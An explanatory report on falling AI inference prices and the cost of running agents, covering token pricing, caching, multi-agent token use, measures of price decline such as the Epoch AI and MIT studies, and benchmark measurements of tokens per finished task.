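# Falling inference prices and the cost of running many AI agents

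## What tokens, prices and agents are, and how they make up a bill

Inference means running a trained AI model to produce output. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, sell inference on their large language models by the token, a unit of text roughly the length of a short word. The price of a token at any given level of performance has fallen steeply since 2021. Over the same years, models began to write out long reasoning before they answer, and then to work as agents, which take many steps on a task and use far more tokens than a chatbot does for a reply. Developers now also run agents in groups. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for its most capable generally available model, reports that in testing the model could coordinate hundreds of subordinate agents, sometimes more than a thousand. The cost of such work falls only if the price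 per token drops faster than the number of tokens grows.

### Tokens and their three prices

A token can be a whole word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a single character. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb for English that 100 tokens make about 75 words. Models split text differently, so the same page can come to a different number of tokens in each. This makes a comparison of their prices per token slightly inaccurate, even before considering the quality of their answers. Anthropic's *Pricing* puts an average web page at about 2,500 tokens and a research paper in PDF at about 125,000.

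Providers quote prices per million tokens and charge different rates for fresh input, cached input and output. Fresh input is text that the provider processes from scratch, such as a question, a document or a set of instructions. Cached input is text that the customer sends again after the provider has already processed and stored it. Output is everything the model writes. On OpenAI's rate card for business customers in late 2026, a million tokens on the mid-priced model GPT-6 Sol cost $2 as fresh input, $0.20 as cached input and $10 as output. The stronger GPT-6 Astra costs five times as much for each kind of token.

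Output tokens cost more than input tokens because the chip takes longer to process each one. Running a model means fetching its parameters, the billions of numbers it learned in training, from memory and doing arithmetic with them. When a model reads a prompt, it processes the tokens in parallel, so one pass over the parameters serves thousands of tokens. When it writes, it must produce tokens one at a time, because each depends on the ones before it. A 200-token reply takes 200 passes, as Anthropic's *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions* explains, and the chip spends most of that time waiting for data from memory.

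Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, puts this into a formula. In the simplest case, a short conversation on a single chip:

> chip time per written token = the larger of pN/(bB) and 2N/C

Here N is the number of parameters, p the bytes per parameter, B the bytes the chip can fetch per second, C the arithmetic operations it can do per second, and b the number of requests it serves at once. The expression pN/(bB) is the time spent on memory, and 2N/C is the time spent on arithmetic. A larger b spreads each fetch over more requests. With two-byte parameters and the nominal speeds of an Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, the two times are equal when b is about 300. A chip serving one request at a time would therefore use about a third of one percent of its arithmetic capacity.

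Ruf and Detyniecki (2026) measured a case close to that extreme in *The Cost of Context*. They ran small models one request at a time, and with efficient serving software an output token took roughly 750 to 850 times the energy of an input token. The gap between commercial output and input prices is far smaller because providers generate output for many customers at once. The size of these groups is limited, since very large ones slow down everyone's reply. Erdil estimates that at speeds customers accept, chips use 3 to 5 times less of their arithmetic capacity when writing than when reading. OpenAI and Anthropic now mostly charge five times as much for output as for input, the top of that range.

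Cached input costs less because the provider stores the state it computes when reading a prompt, and can load that state if the next request begins with exactly the same tokens. The usual charge is a tenth of the input price, and on Claude Fable 5.2 it is a fortieth ($0.20 against $8). A small change near the top of a request means that everything after it is charged as fresh input. The stored state also expires, after five minutes or an hour on Anthropic's service.

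### One small repair, done four ways

Suppose a programmer has a failing test, a short program that checks other code and reports an error. The test file is 2,000 tokens long and the code it checks is 3,000. The token counts that follow are illustrative round numbers, and the prices are those of GPT-6 Sol.

With a plain model, the programmer pastes in both files and gets back a correction and a short explanation totaling 500 tokens. That costs 1.5 cents.

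A reasoning model writes out intermediate working before it answers. According to OpenAI's guide to these models, this can take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem. The customer never sees these tokens but pays for them as output. If the model writes 4,000 tokens of working in this example, the same visible answer costs 5.5 cents. Customers can ask for more or less reasoning effort, but the price per token is the same at every setting, so the price list doesn't show the added cost of more reasoning.

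An agent is a language model that works in a loop. A program carries out each action in the model's output, such as opening a file or running a command, and sends back the result, until the task is done. Anthropic's guide to Claude Code, its coding agent, follows a repair like this one through five requests. The agent reads the test file, reads the code, makes an edit, runs the test and reports that it passed. Each request contains the whole conversation so far. Suppose the agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions, each reply takes 1,000 tokens, and the edit and the test run each return another 1,000. The five requests are then 10,000, 13,000, 17,000, 19,000 and 21,000 tokens long. That makes 80,000 tokens of input for a job involving 5,000 tokens of files. The bill comes to 10.4 cents because 59,000 of the input tokens are cached, and would be 21 cents if they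 were not. The bill counts each reply first as output and then as input to every later request.

Long sessions make this much worse, because total input grows with the square of the number of requests. If the starting instructions take *S* tokens and each step adds *a* tokens, then *n* requests carry *nS* + *a* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens of input. At 3,000 tokens a step, a session of 40 requests sends 2.74 million tokens of input, 34 times as many as a session of five. With caching, the bill rises only about elevenfold, to $1.18. The provider's costs rise too, because the chip has to fetch the stored conversation again for every token it writes. Erdil calculates that for Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters, this fetching alone takes about $6 of chip time per million output tokens when the conversation is 100,000 tokens long. OpenAI passes some of this cost on by doubling the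 input price on most of its services for requests above 272,000 tokens. Anthropic charges a flat rate for its recent models up to a million tokens.

In a multi-agent design, several agents share a task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) defines such a system by its agents, their shared environment, their communication pattern and the policy that orchestrates them. In a common arrangement, which Anthropic offers in Claude Code as "agent teams", one lead agent assigns work and combines the results. Each teammate keeps its own conversation, so each one reads the instructions and files for itself. Agents also use tokens to send each other messages, and *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls these communication tokens. Providers don't price them separately, but bill them as output when one agent writes them and as input when another reads them.

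A lead agent could instead have three helpers try to fix the failing test independently, then pick the best attempt. Each helper makes the same five requests as the single agent. The lead makes two requests of its own, one to assign the work and one to read the three reports of 1,000 tokens each. If no agent can use another's cache, the team uses 281,000 tokens and costs 36 cents.

| Design | Fresh input | Cached input | Output | All tokens | Cost |
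|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 5,000 | 0 | 500 | 5,500 | $0.015 |
| Reasoning model | 5,000 | 0 | 4,500 | 9,500 | $0.055 |
| Single agent | 21,000 | 59,000 | 5,000 | 85,000 | $0.104 |
| Lead and three helpers | 77,000 | 187,000 | 17,000 | 281,000 | $0.361 |

A job this small doesn't need a team, and Anthropic's guide calls a subagent "just overhead" in such cases. Real teams also tend to divide a job instead of repeating it, which shortens each agent's conversation and reduces rereading. In the software-building tasks of *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), tokens per agent were lowest at around eight agents, though total tokens kept rising beyond that.

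The table also shows that cost does not rise in proportion to the number of tokens. The token multiplier is the number of tokens one design uses divided by the number a simpler design uses for the same task. From the reasoning model to the single agent, the multiplier is about 9, but the cost less than doubles because most of the extra tokens are cached. From the plain model to the reasoning model, the multiplier is 1.7, but the cost nearly quadruples because all the extra tokens are output. A claim such as "agents use ten times the tokens" is therefore of little use for estimating a bill unless it specifies the kind of token.

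### The cost identity

The arithmetic behind the table is the formula that OpenAI prints on its rate card, with one more line for the number of tasks:

> cost of a task = (fresh input tokens × their price) + (cached input tokens × their price) + (output tokens × their price)
>
> total spending = cost per task × number of tasks

Both lines are true by definition, so the difficulty is in finding the right numbers. The identity leaves out some smaller charges. Some price lists include a fee for storing text in the cache. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists $12.50 per million tokens for this, 25% more than the price of fresh input. A surcharge of that size would add about one cent to the single agent's ten. OpenAI and Anthropic also charge $10 per thousand web searches. Speed affects the bill more than either of these fees, as Anthropic charges half price for work that can wait and double for Claude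 Opus 5.5 in fast mode. A "task" must also mean a finished one, because an agent that succeeds on half its attempts costs twice as much per success as per attempt.

A task that uses 100,000 tokens at an average price of $10 per million costs $1. If the price falls tenfold, to $1 per million, and a new design uses ten times as many tokens, the task still costs $1. With five times as many tokens it would cost $0.50, and with thirty times as many it would cost $3. The tenfold changes cancel exactly only if the mix of fresh, cached and output tokens stays the same, or if the average price already accounts for the new mix.

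On the current rate card, OpenAI's cheapest model, GPT-6 Luna, costs exactly a twentieth as much as GPT-6 Sol for all three kinds of token. Running the lead and three helpers on Luna would cost 1.8 cents, compared with 1.5 cents for the single plain answer from Sol. This assumes that Luna can do the job and would use the same number of tokens.

### Three questions that sound like one

Arguments about whether AI is getting cheaper often run together three questions with different answers.

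To find out whether a task has become cheaper, one fixes the task and the quality of the result and looks for the cheapest way to get it at each date. Appenzeller (2024) did this for prices per token in *Welcome to LLMflation*, written for the venture capital firm a16z. In November 2021, GPT-3 was the only model on sale that scored 42 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and it cost $60 per million tokens. Three years later, a small model with the same score cost $0.06. These are past prices reported by an investor with an interest in the result, and newer measurements give a range of rates of decline. The fall in the price per token equals the fall in the cost of a task only if the cheaper model needs no more tokens.

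The list price of the newest systems has hardly changed. Appenzeller noticed that o1, OpenAI's leading model in late 2024, cost $60 per million output tokens, the same as GPT-3 at launch. Two years later, Claude Fable 5.2 costs $40 and GPT-6 Astra $50. The cost of running the best system therefore depends mostly on how many tokens it uses. Reasoning increased that number, but OpenAI says it trained Astra to finish tasks in fewer tokens and with fewer retries, which would make a finished task cheaper at the same price per token.

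Whether total spending falls also depends on the number of tasks, and people do more of something when it gets cheaper or better. Ramp's *How much do AI tokens cost businesses?* covers customers of a company that sells software for tracking such spending. Between January 2025 and April 2026, their token use grew elevenfold and their spending sixfold, so the average price they paid per token fell by about 46 percent. The figures cannot separate heavier tasks from more numerous ones, so they do not settle whether cheaper tokens caused the growth. The growth would have to be caused that way to be an example of the Jevons paradox, in which more efficient use of a resource raises its total consumption.

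An estimate can work through the identity one term at a time, starting with price, both for a fixed level of performance and for the best model available. Multiplying price by the number of tokens per task gives the bill for a many-agent design, which can be compared with the value of the work. The next term is the number of tasks and how it responds to a lower cost per task, with the actual spending of businesses and AI companies as a check. The calculation can then be reversed, going from a budget and a stock of chips to the number of agents that could work at the same time, and the result can be compared with forecasts of very large AI workforces.

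## How to measure the fall in price

Three common measures of the price of a token gave very different results in 2026. The list price is what a provider publishes for a million tokens on a particular model, and it shows what a request would cost today. The fixed-capability price is the lowest price at which anyone sells a set level of performance, and it shows whether a given job has become cheaper. The effective price is what customers paid divided by the total number of tokens they used. It falls when providers cut their prices, but also when customers move to a cheaper model or send more cached text.

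### List prices

These were the list prices of some leading models in the autumn of 2026, in dollars per million tokens:

| Model | Fresh input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2.00 | $0.20 | $10.00 |
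| GPT-6.1 Terra | $1.00 | $0.05 | $5.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 |

Most of these figures come from the price lists of OpenAI and Anthropic. The figures for GPT-6.2 Astra, released on November 17, come from *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a page by the price tracker ModelIndex.ai. The list price of the best systems fell by a fifth within about two months, from the $10 for input and $50 for output that both companies charged for their top models in September.

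Analysts often compare models by a blended price, an average that gives the price of fresh input three times the weight of the price of output. GPT-6.1 Sol costs $4.00 per million tokens by this measure. The blend leaves out cached input, so it is a poor guide to what agents cost.

The size of a fall in list prices depends heavily on the starting date. OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 in December 2025 at $1.75 for input and $14 for output (TestingCatalog, 2025). By June 2026, according to the timeline in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026), the company charged $5 and $30 for GPT-5.5 and for its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6.1 Sol followed in late September at $2 and $10. The blended price therefore rose from $4.81 to $11.25, then fell to $4.00, a drop of 64 percent from June but only 17 percent from the previous December.

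Providers seldom change the price of a model once it is on sale. OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers can use models from many companies. Of 421 paid models listed there, 320 kept the same price over the 90 days up to November 19, according to overfeed.news' *OpenRouter price changes* (2026). Almost half of the open-weight models changed price at least once, compared with 6 percent of the closed ones, probably because several companies can host the same open-weight model and compete on price. Increases were nearly as common as cuts in November, when 129 changes lowered a price and 123 raised one, according to overfeed.news' *OpenRouter in November 2026* (2026). List prices fall mainly when a new model replaces an old one, and because the new model is usually better, a like-for-like comparison has to hold quality fixed.

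### The lowest price for a fixed score

To measure a fixed-capability price, one can use Appenzeller's method and find the cheapest model with a given benchmark score at each date. A constant percentage fall becomes a straight line when one plots the logarithm of the price against time. The slope of the best-fitting line gives the yearly rate:

> ln(price) = a − b × (time in years)
>
> yearly fall = e^b

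Epoch AI, a research group, did this in 2025 for 21 combinations of benchmark and score. One was a score of 33 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. The original GPT-4 reached that score in March 2023 at $37.50 per million tokens. GPT-4 Turbo brought the price down to $15 in November, Claude 3 Haiku to $0.50 the following March, and Gemini 1.5 Flash to $0.13 in May 2024. The price then hardly moved, and in December Phi 4, a small Microsoft model, cost $0.12. The fitted line falls from $53 to $0.08 over these 21 months, or 40-fold per year. The first and last actual prices give about 27-fold per year.

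Across all 21 combinations, Epoch AI found yearly falls between 9-fold and 900-fold. The slowest was for matching GPT-3.5 Turbo on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, where the price went from $3.25 to $0.12 in 18 months. The fastest was for matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond. The yearly rates on GPQA Diamond alone, worked out from Epoch AI's fitted prices, show how unstable the method can be:

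| Score to match | Length of the series | Models in the fit | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% (GPT-4) | 21 months | 6 | about 40-fold |
| 50% (GPT-4 Turbo) | 13 months | 6 | about 47-fold |
| 53% (GPT-4o) | 7 months | 4 | about 900-fold |
| 56% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 7.5 months | 4 | about 250-fold |

Raising the required score from 50 to 53 percent makes the yearly rate nearly twenty times higher, even though both series end on the same day with the same model, Phi 4 at $0.12. The rates differ because the 53 percent series starts six months later, which leaves out a period in which the price only halved. The formula extrapolates the 900-fold yearly fall from an observed fall of about 60-fold in seven months.

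Phi 4 is the last point in nine of the 21 series. If it does better on exams than in ordinary use, all nine rates are too high. Epoch AI notes that the fastest declines all came in the most recent year of its data, so it is less clear that they will last. The longest series, which tracks the price of matching GPT-3 on MMLU, is steadier. That price fell about 12-fold a year over nearly three years, close to the tenfold rate that follows from Appenzeller's figures for the same exam.

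### The cost of running a whole benchmark

Epoch AI measured the price per token, which doesn't account for changes in the number of tokens a task needs. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimated the cost of running each model through an entire benchmark.

The MIT group took the lowest input and output prices for each model from archived pages of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares models. These prices cover April 2024 to November 2025. The group took each model's score and the number of tokens it used, including hidden reasoning, from Epoch AI's records, then multiplied tokens by prices to get the cost of a run. The study covers a set of problems in the style of AIME (an American mathematics competition), GPQA Diamond, and SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix bugs in real software. GPQA Diamond has the most data, with 138 prices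 for 93 models, while SWE-bench Verified has only 21 prices for 19 models.

Gundlach and colleagues did not fix one score. They used all the scores at once, in a regression that adjusts for performance:

> ln(cost of a run) = β₀ + β₁ × ln(score / (1 − score)) + β₂ × (time in years)

The score is a fraction between 0 and 1. The transformation treats a gain from 90 to 95 percent as larger than one from 50 to 55, because the last few points are harder to get. The coefficient β₂ is the yearly change in log cost at equal performance, so the cost falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) each year. The main estimates leave out any model that an earlier model had beaten on both score and cost.

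| Benchmark | Yearly fall, best-value models | 90% confidence interval | Yearly fall, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8-fold |
| AIME-style problems | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | 1.6-fold |

The study summarizes this as a 5- to 10-fold fall each year. That is the best available rate for planning, although the evidence for software work is weak. SWE-bench Verified is the benchmark that most resembles the work of coding agents, and its interval includes values below 1, which mean that costs rose. The interval is therefore consistent with no progress.

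Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their rates are so much lower than most of Epoch AI's. They count the extra tokens that reasoning models use, their data start later and so miss the first years of the market, and they have nearly ten times as many models per benchmark. They agree with Epoch AI that the price of a high score falls faster than the price of a low one. On GPQA Diamond, the cost of matching the best group of models fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the weakest group. A new capability usually appears first in a large, expensive model, so its price can fall a long way as smaller models catch up. The price has much less room to fall once small models have the capability.

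The study also estimates how much of the fall came from better algorithms. It uses open-weight models because anyone can host them, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. For the best-value open-weight models, the cost of a GPQA Diamond run fell 4.6-fold a year. Hardware of a given performance got about 30 percent cheaper each year, which accounts for a factor of 1.4. Removing the hardware effect leaves a 3.2-fold fall a year, and the same calculation for AIME-style problems gives 3.3. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that better algorithms cut the cost roughly threefold each year. They attribute the difference between open and closed models to shrinking profit margins.

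This threefold figure is less certain than the overall trend. It is what remains after subtracting the effect of cheaper hardware, so it includes better training data and distillation (training a small model on a larger one's output) as well as faster methods of running a model. It also depends on which models are included. Across all open-weight models, the cost of a GPQA Diamond run fell only 1.2-fold a year, a smaller fall than cheaper hardware alone would produce.

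The cost of running the record-holding model rose 3- to 18-fold a year, depending on the benchmark, even as any given level of performance became cheaper. This range is rough because Gundlach and colleagues had only five to seven record-setting models for each benchmark. They explain the rise with an example. If prices fall tenfold but the next small gain takes a hundred times as much computation, a new record costs ten times as much as the old one. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at high effort on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Roughly half of the measured progress on GPQA Diamond came with higher spending per run, but the effect was much smaller on the other two benchmarks.

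The data end in November 2025, and the pattern at the frontier appears to have changed since then. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both models get better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. Astra's list price also fell, so OpenAI's best model probably became cheaper to run between September and November 2026. The fall in price at fixed performance seems to have continued. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* (2026) puts the cost per task of GPT-5.6 Luna at about 6 percent of what comparable models cost a year earlier. That would be a 17-fold fall, but the estimate comes from the company that sells the model and had just cut its price.

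### What customers paid in 2026

Effective prices rose into the spring of 2026 and then roughly halved. Phillips (2026), in *The AI boom has a new complication*, reports two indexes. The index from the data company Silicon Data, which weights token prices by how much customers use each model, peaked at $2.07 per million tokens in late May and fell below $1 in October. Ramp's index, which covers what businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic, fell 48 percent from a peak of $1.22 in late February to about $0.63. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, had given Ramp's peak as $1.15 in March, so the published versions of this index differ slightly. Woolf reproduces a third series, from the web-hosting company Vercel, in which the cost per token fell to 43 percent of its April level.

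Part of this came from real price cuts. On July 30 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 percent, to $0.20 for input and $1.20 for output. It cut the mid-range GPT-5.6 Terra by 20 percent, to $2 and $12, and left GPT-5.6 Sol at $5 and $30. In August it temporarily lowered Sol to $4 and $20. On September 22 it released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna at half their predecessors' prices, bringing the fall in Luna's price to about 90 percent in three months. A week later it halved the price of cached input with GPT-6.1 Sol.

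Anthropic's cuts were smaller, except on cached input. On September 1 it released Claude Fable 5.1, with the price of cached input cut from $1 to $0.25 per million tokens and other prices unchanged. Claude Opus 5.5, released on the same day as GPT-6 Sol, cost 20 percent less than Opus 5 for fresh input and output, and 60 percent less for cached input.

OpenAI attributes its July price cuts to greater efficiency. It reports that rewriting the low-level code that runs on its chips helped reduce the cost of serving a model by 20 percent, and that other experiments made token generation more than 15 percent more efficient. Even if both gains applied fully to Luna, they would explain a price cut of only about 30 percent, and Luna's price fell by 80 percent. The rest must have come from savings OpenAI did not describe or from its profit margin.

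Competition gave the company a reason to accept a lower margin. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) points to cheaper Chinese open-weight models, which had pressured OpenAI and Anthropic to show that their own models were worth the higher price. The Chinese company DeepSeek had been selling its V4 Flash model since April at $0.14 for input and $0.28 for output. Woolf notes that without the cut, Luna would have ranked behind another DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, in OpenAI's own comparison of quality and cost per task.

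Customers also moved to cheaper models. Roytburg reports that the share of business usage going to the strongest models fell from 53 percent in early August to 45 percent in September. Over about the same period, the effective price per million tokens fell 38 percent to $0.48 at OpenAI and 22 percent to $0.90 at Anthropic. OpenAI's share of tokens also grew, which would have lowered the combined average price even if neither company's price had changed.

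### Separating price cuts from changes in the mix

OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) shows most clearly how much the mix matters. The marketplace classifies each customer's access key as agentic or human based on behavior such as how often it calls tools and how quickly one request follows another. Between the week of January 5 and the week of November 9, the price agentic customers paid per million tokens fell 88 percent, from $1.00 to $0.12, while the price human customers paid fell 50 percent, from $0.82 to $0.41. Both groups buy from the same price lists, so most of the difference must come from which models and which kinds of token they buy.

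Agents buy mostly cached input because they resend the whole conversation at every step. By October their average request was 24 times as long as a human customer's, and input made up 99 percent of their tokens. On OpenRouter, average prices are nearly 8 times as high for fresh input as for cached input, and 28 times as high for output as for cached input. If output is 1 percent of an agent's tokens and the cached share of its input rises from half to nine tenths, the average price per token falls by about 59 percent at these ratios, with no change in list prices.

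The move to open-weight models had a similarly large effect. Their share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 31 percent in the first week of December 2025 to 73 percent in the week of November 9. Closed models accounted for nearly three quarters of spending even then, which implies that their tokens cost about eight times as much as those from open-weight models. If that ratio had held all year, the shift alone would have halved the average price. The actual average fell 84 percent between early January and late November. By this rough calculation, caching, price cuts and the choice of cheaper models within each group must have reduced the price by a further two thirds or so.

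Similar declines in two indexes can therefore have different causes. Steve Hou, head of research at Silicon Data, told Phillips that the company's index fell partly because customers moved to open models. That shift cannot directly lower Ramp's index, because the index covers only OpenAI and Anthropic, and only 3.6 percent of businesses on Ramp's platform use open-source or Chinese models. The decline in Ramp's index has to come from price cuts by OpenAI and Anthropic, more caching, and customers choosing the two companies' cheaper models.

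Anyone with a breakdown of their own usage can separate these effects. Pricing the same tokens at the old and new rates gives the real price cut, and pricing the old and new sets of tokens at the same rates gives the effect of the mix. The table shows both for the coding agent from the earlier example, in its short session of five requests and its long session of 40. The figures assume that both models use the same number of tokens.

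| Session | GPT-5.6 Sol, June prices | GPT-6.1 Sol, late September prices |
|---|---|---|
| 5 requests, 85,000 tokens | $0.28 ($3.35 per million) | $0.10 ($1.15 per million) |
| 40 requests, 2.78 million tokens | $3.14 ($1.13 per million) | $0.92 ($0.33 per million) |

Price cuts made the short session 66 percent cheaper and the long one 71 percent cheaper. At June prices, switching from short to long sessions also lowers the effective price by two thirds, even though each session costs eleven times as much. A customer who ran short sessions in June and long ones in September would see the effective price fall by 90 percent while the cost of a session more than tripled. OpenRouter's 88 percent fall for agentic customers is therefore compatible with either a lower or a higher cost per task.

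### Common errors

Many striking claims about falling prices compare models of unequal quality. GPT-5.6 Sol cost $5 per million input tokens in June and GPT-6 Luna cost $0.10 in September, but this is not a 50-fold fall in price, because the two were never substitutes. Comparing models with the same name can also mislead. GPT-6 Sol cost half as much as its predecessor, but Woolf called its performance a "dud", and OpenAI released a replacement a week later. Matching models by benchmark score helps only if the benchmark resembles the work. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Luna outperformed Claude Fable 5 on one test of professional tasks, Agents' Last Exam, at nearly 99 percent lower cost per task. Both models were on sale at the time, so the figure measures a gap between two products on one test, not how fast prices fell.

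Pricing cached work at the list price of fresh input produces errors of a similar size. At the conventional blend of $4.00 per million tokens, the long session on GPT-6.1 Sol would cost about $11, twelve times its actual cost. Indexes built on list prices have the same problem. The Grid's *Basket Unit Cost* (2026) prices the models with the highest customer spending on OpenRouter, using a blend of three parts input to one part output and no caching. It was $5.11 per million tokens on October 22, when Silicon Data's index was below $1. Such an index can track changes in published rates, but it can't estimate anyone's bill.

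An estimate can also give caching too much weight. Woolf estimates that cached input makes up 96 to 99 percent of a coding agent's "token expenditure", and that Anthropic's 75 percent cut to the price of cached input therefore made Fable 5.1 about 70 to 75 percent cheaper to use. This follows only if the 96 to 99 percent is a share of the cost rather than of the tokens. In the long session, 94 percent of the tokens are cached, but they account for 44 percent of the cost at Fable 5's prices, so the cut would reduce the total cost by a third.

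The worst mistake in a long-range forecast is to extend the fastest trend. In December 2024, Phi 4 matched GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond for $0.12 per million tokens. If that price had kept falling 900-fold a year, it would have been well below a millionth of a dollar two years later. OpenAI's cheapest model in the table above costs $0.10 per million tokens of fresh input, though it is far better than GPT-4o was. Such trends probably end partly because providers tend to replace a cheap model with a better one at a similar price, and have little reason to keep selling the old quality for less and less.

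The MIT rates are a safer basis for a forecast, as long as the forecast includes their uncertainty. If prices fell 5- to 10-fold a year, a task that costs $1 today would cost between 1 and 4 cents in two years. The confidence interval for GPQA Diamond alone widens that range to between just under 1 cent and 17 cents. The MIT rates already include changes in the number of tokens a model needs to answer a benchmark question, so adjusting them for growth in token use would count that growth twice. Epoch AI's rates are per token, so they do need the adjustment.

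## How to measure the growth in tokens per task

Providers publish the price of a token, but not how many tokens a task will take. That number depends on the model, the program that runs it and the task, and it varies a good deal by chance. The measured growth also depends on whether one counts tokens per request or per task. In the earlier example of the failing test, the single agent used about three times as many tokens per request as the plain model, but about fifteen times as many for the whole task, because it made five requests instead of one.

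### Counting to a finished task

The provider charges for failed attempts as well as successful ones, so both belong in the count:

> tokens per completed task = tokens used in all attempts ÷ number of correct results

If a share *p* of attempts succeed, and successful and failed attempts use *S* and *F* tokens on average, this is the same as:

> tokens per completed task = S + F × (1 − p)/p

Suppose an agent succeeds on 60 percent of attempts, using 1 million tokens when it succeeds and 2 million when it fails. Counting the failures, each success takes an average of 2.33 million tokens, more than twice the average for successful runs alone. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a review of research on agents' token use, reports that failed attempts do use more tokens than successful ones. The extra tokens go to viewing the same files again, retrying in loops, and working on after the agent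 already has a passing solution.

The same division works for cost. *TreasuryQA Bench* (Tambi, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on 70 questions about old US Treasury records, with three attempts at each. An agent had to find the right document among 1,435 scanned files in an online drive, read the page and reply with one exact figure. The table shows seven of the agents. Its last column divides the cost of an attempt, at October 2026 list prices, by the share of attempts that succeeded.

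| Model | Cost per attempt | Attempts solved | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $0.25 | 37.1% | $0.67 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $0.62 | 51.4% | $1.21 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $1.56 | 64.8% | $2.41 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $2.45 | 60.0% | $4.08 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $1.17 | 16.7% | $7.01 |
| Kimi K3 | $2.55 | 27.6% | $9.24 |
| Grok 4.7 | $3.55 | 18.1% | $19.61 |

GPT-5.6 Terra costs 25 percent less than Claude Opus 5.5 per attempt but almost three times as much per correct answer.

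These averages don't mean that a customer can get the missing answers by trying again. If every attempt by Opus had an independent 65 percent chance of success, three attempts would solve 96 percent of the questions at least once. The three attempts actually solved 81 percent, because agents in this test usually got a question right every time or never. Opus's attempts cost $328 in total and solved 57 different questions, or $5.75 per question solved. A customer who could recognize a correct answer would stop sooner and pay less. But about three quarters of the failed attempts on this benchmark ended with a wrong number rather than an admission of failure, so someone would have to check the answers. Checking adds to the cost of the task but doesn't appear in the token count.

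### What a marketplace can measure

The largest public record of how agents use tokens comes from OpenRouter, the marketplace cited for prices in the previous section. In October 2026, the average agentic request there contained 86,200 tokens, 99 percent of them input, while the average human request contained about 3,500. The agentic average was 24 times the human one, up from 11 times in December 2025. Agentic customers also averaged 112 turns per conversation, compared with 6 for human customers.

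Multiplying the average number of turns by the average tokens per request gives a rough conversation size of 9.7 million tokens for an agent and 21,000 for a human, a ratio of about 460. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the product of two averages can differ from the average of the products and a turn may not match a request exactly. At the average prices the two groups paid in November, the agent's conversation would cost about $1.16 and the human's a little under one cent, a smaller ratio of about 135.

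OpenRouter gives each customer's key a monthly score between 0 and 1 to label it as agentic or human. The score combines seven weighted signals, including the number of turns, the number of tools available, tool calls and timing. Keys that score 0.5 or more count as agentic, those below 0.25 as human, and the rest as mixed. In October, agentic keys used a tool in 80 percent of requests and human keys in 1 percent. The median gap between requests was 8.5 seconds for agentic keys and 47 seconds for human ones.

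The classifier sorts keys by signals that include tool use, speed and number of turns, so the two groups are bound to differ in these, and the gap of 112 turns against 6 is weaker evidence than it looks. The 24-fold gap in request length is more informative because length is not among the signals OpenRouter names, though it names only four of the seven and length could be one of the others.

The "agentic" label also describes how an API key behaves, not who is using it. A person might be closely supervising an "agentic" key, and a company might run a chatbot and a coding agent through the same key. The data don't show whether a conversation finished one task, finished ten or failed. Requests could therefore have grown longer because the same tasks now take more tokens, or because customers have started giving agents longer tasks. Only an experiment that holds the tasks fixed can separate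 these two explanations.

### The same task, many times over

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, using eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model made four attempts at each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software bugs that the MIT group also used. All eight ran in the same agent program, OpenHands, so differences in token use came from the models, not the software around them.

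In the study's main comparison, agentic coding used about 3,500 times as many tokens as answering a single question about code, and 1,200 times as many as a chat about code. These are different jobs, so neither figure is a token multiplier as this report uses the term, but they show how expensive rereading can become. In the step-by-step analysis of Claude Sonnet 4.5, cached input was the largest item in every phase of the work, by both volume and cost, even though it is the cheapest kind of token.

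The results for repeated runs are more useful for planning. The most expensive of a model's four runs at a problem typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. Success rates rose only slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then leveled off. In the expensive runs, agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files.

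Some models also used far more tokens than others on the same problems. On average, Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5. To check whether the heavy users were making progress on harder problems, Bai and colleagues looked separately at 230 problems that every model solved and 100 that every model failed. The ranking of models by token use was the same in both groups. Compared with the solved problems, the failed ones took less than half a million more tokens for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, but about 2 million more for Kimi K2, which kept working on problems it could not solve.

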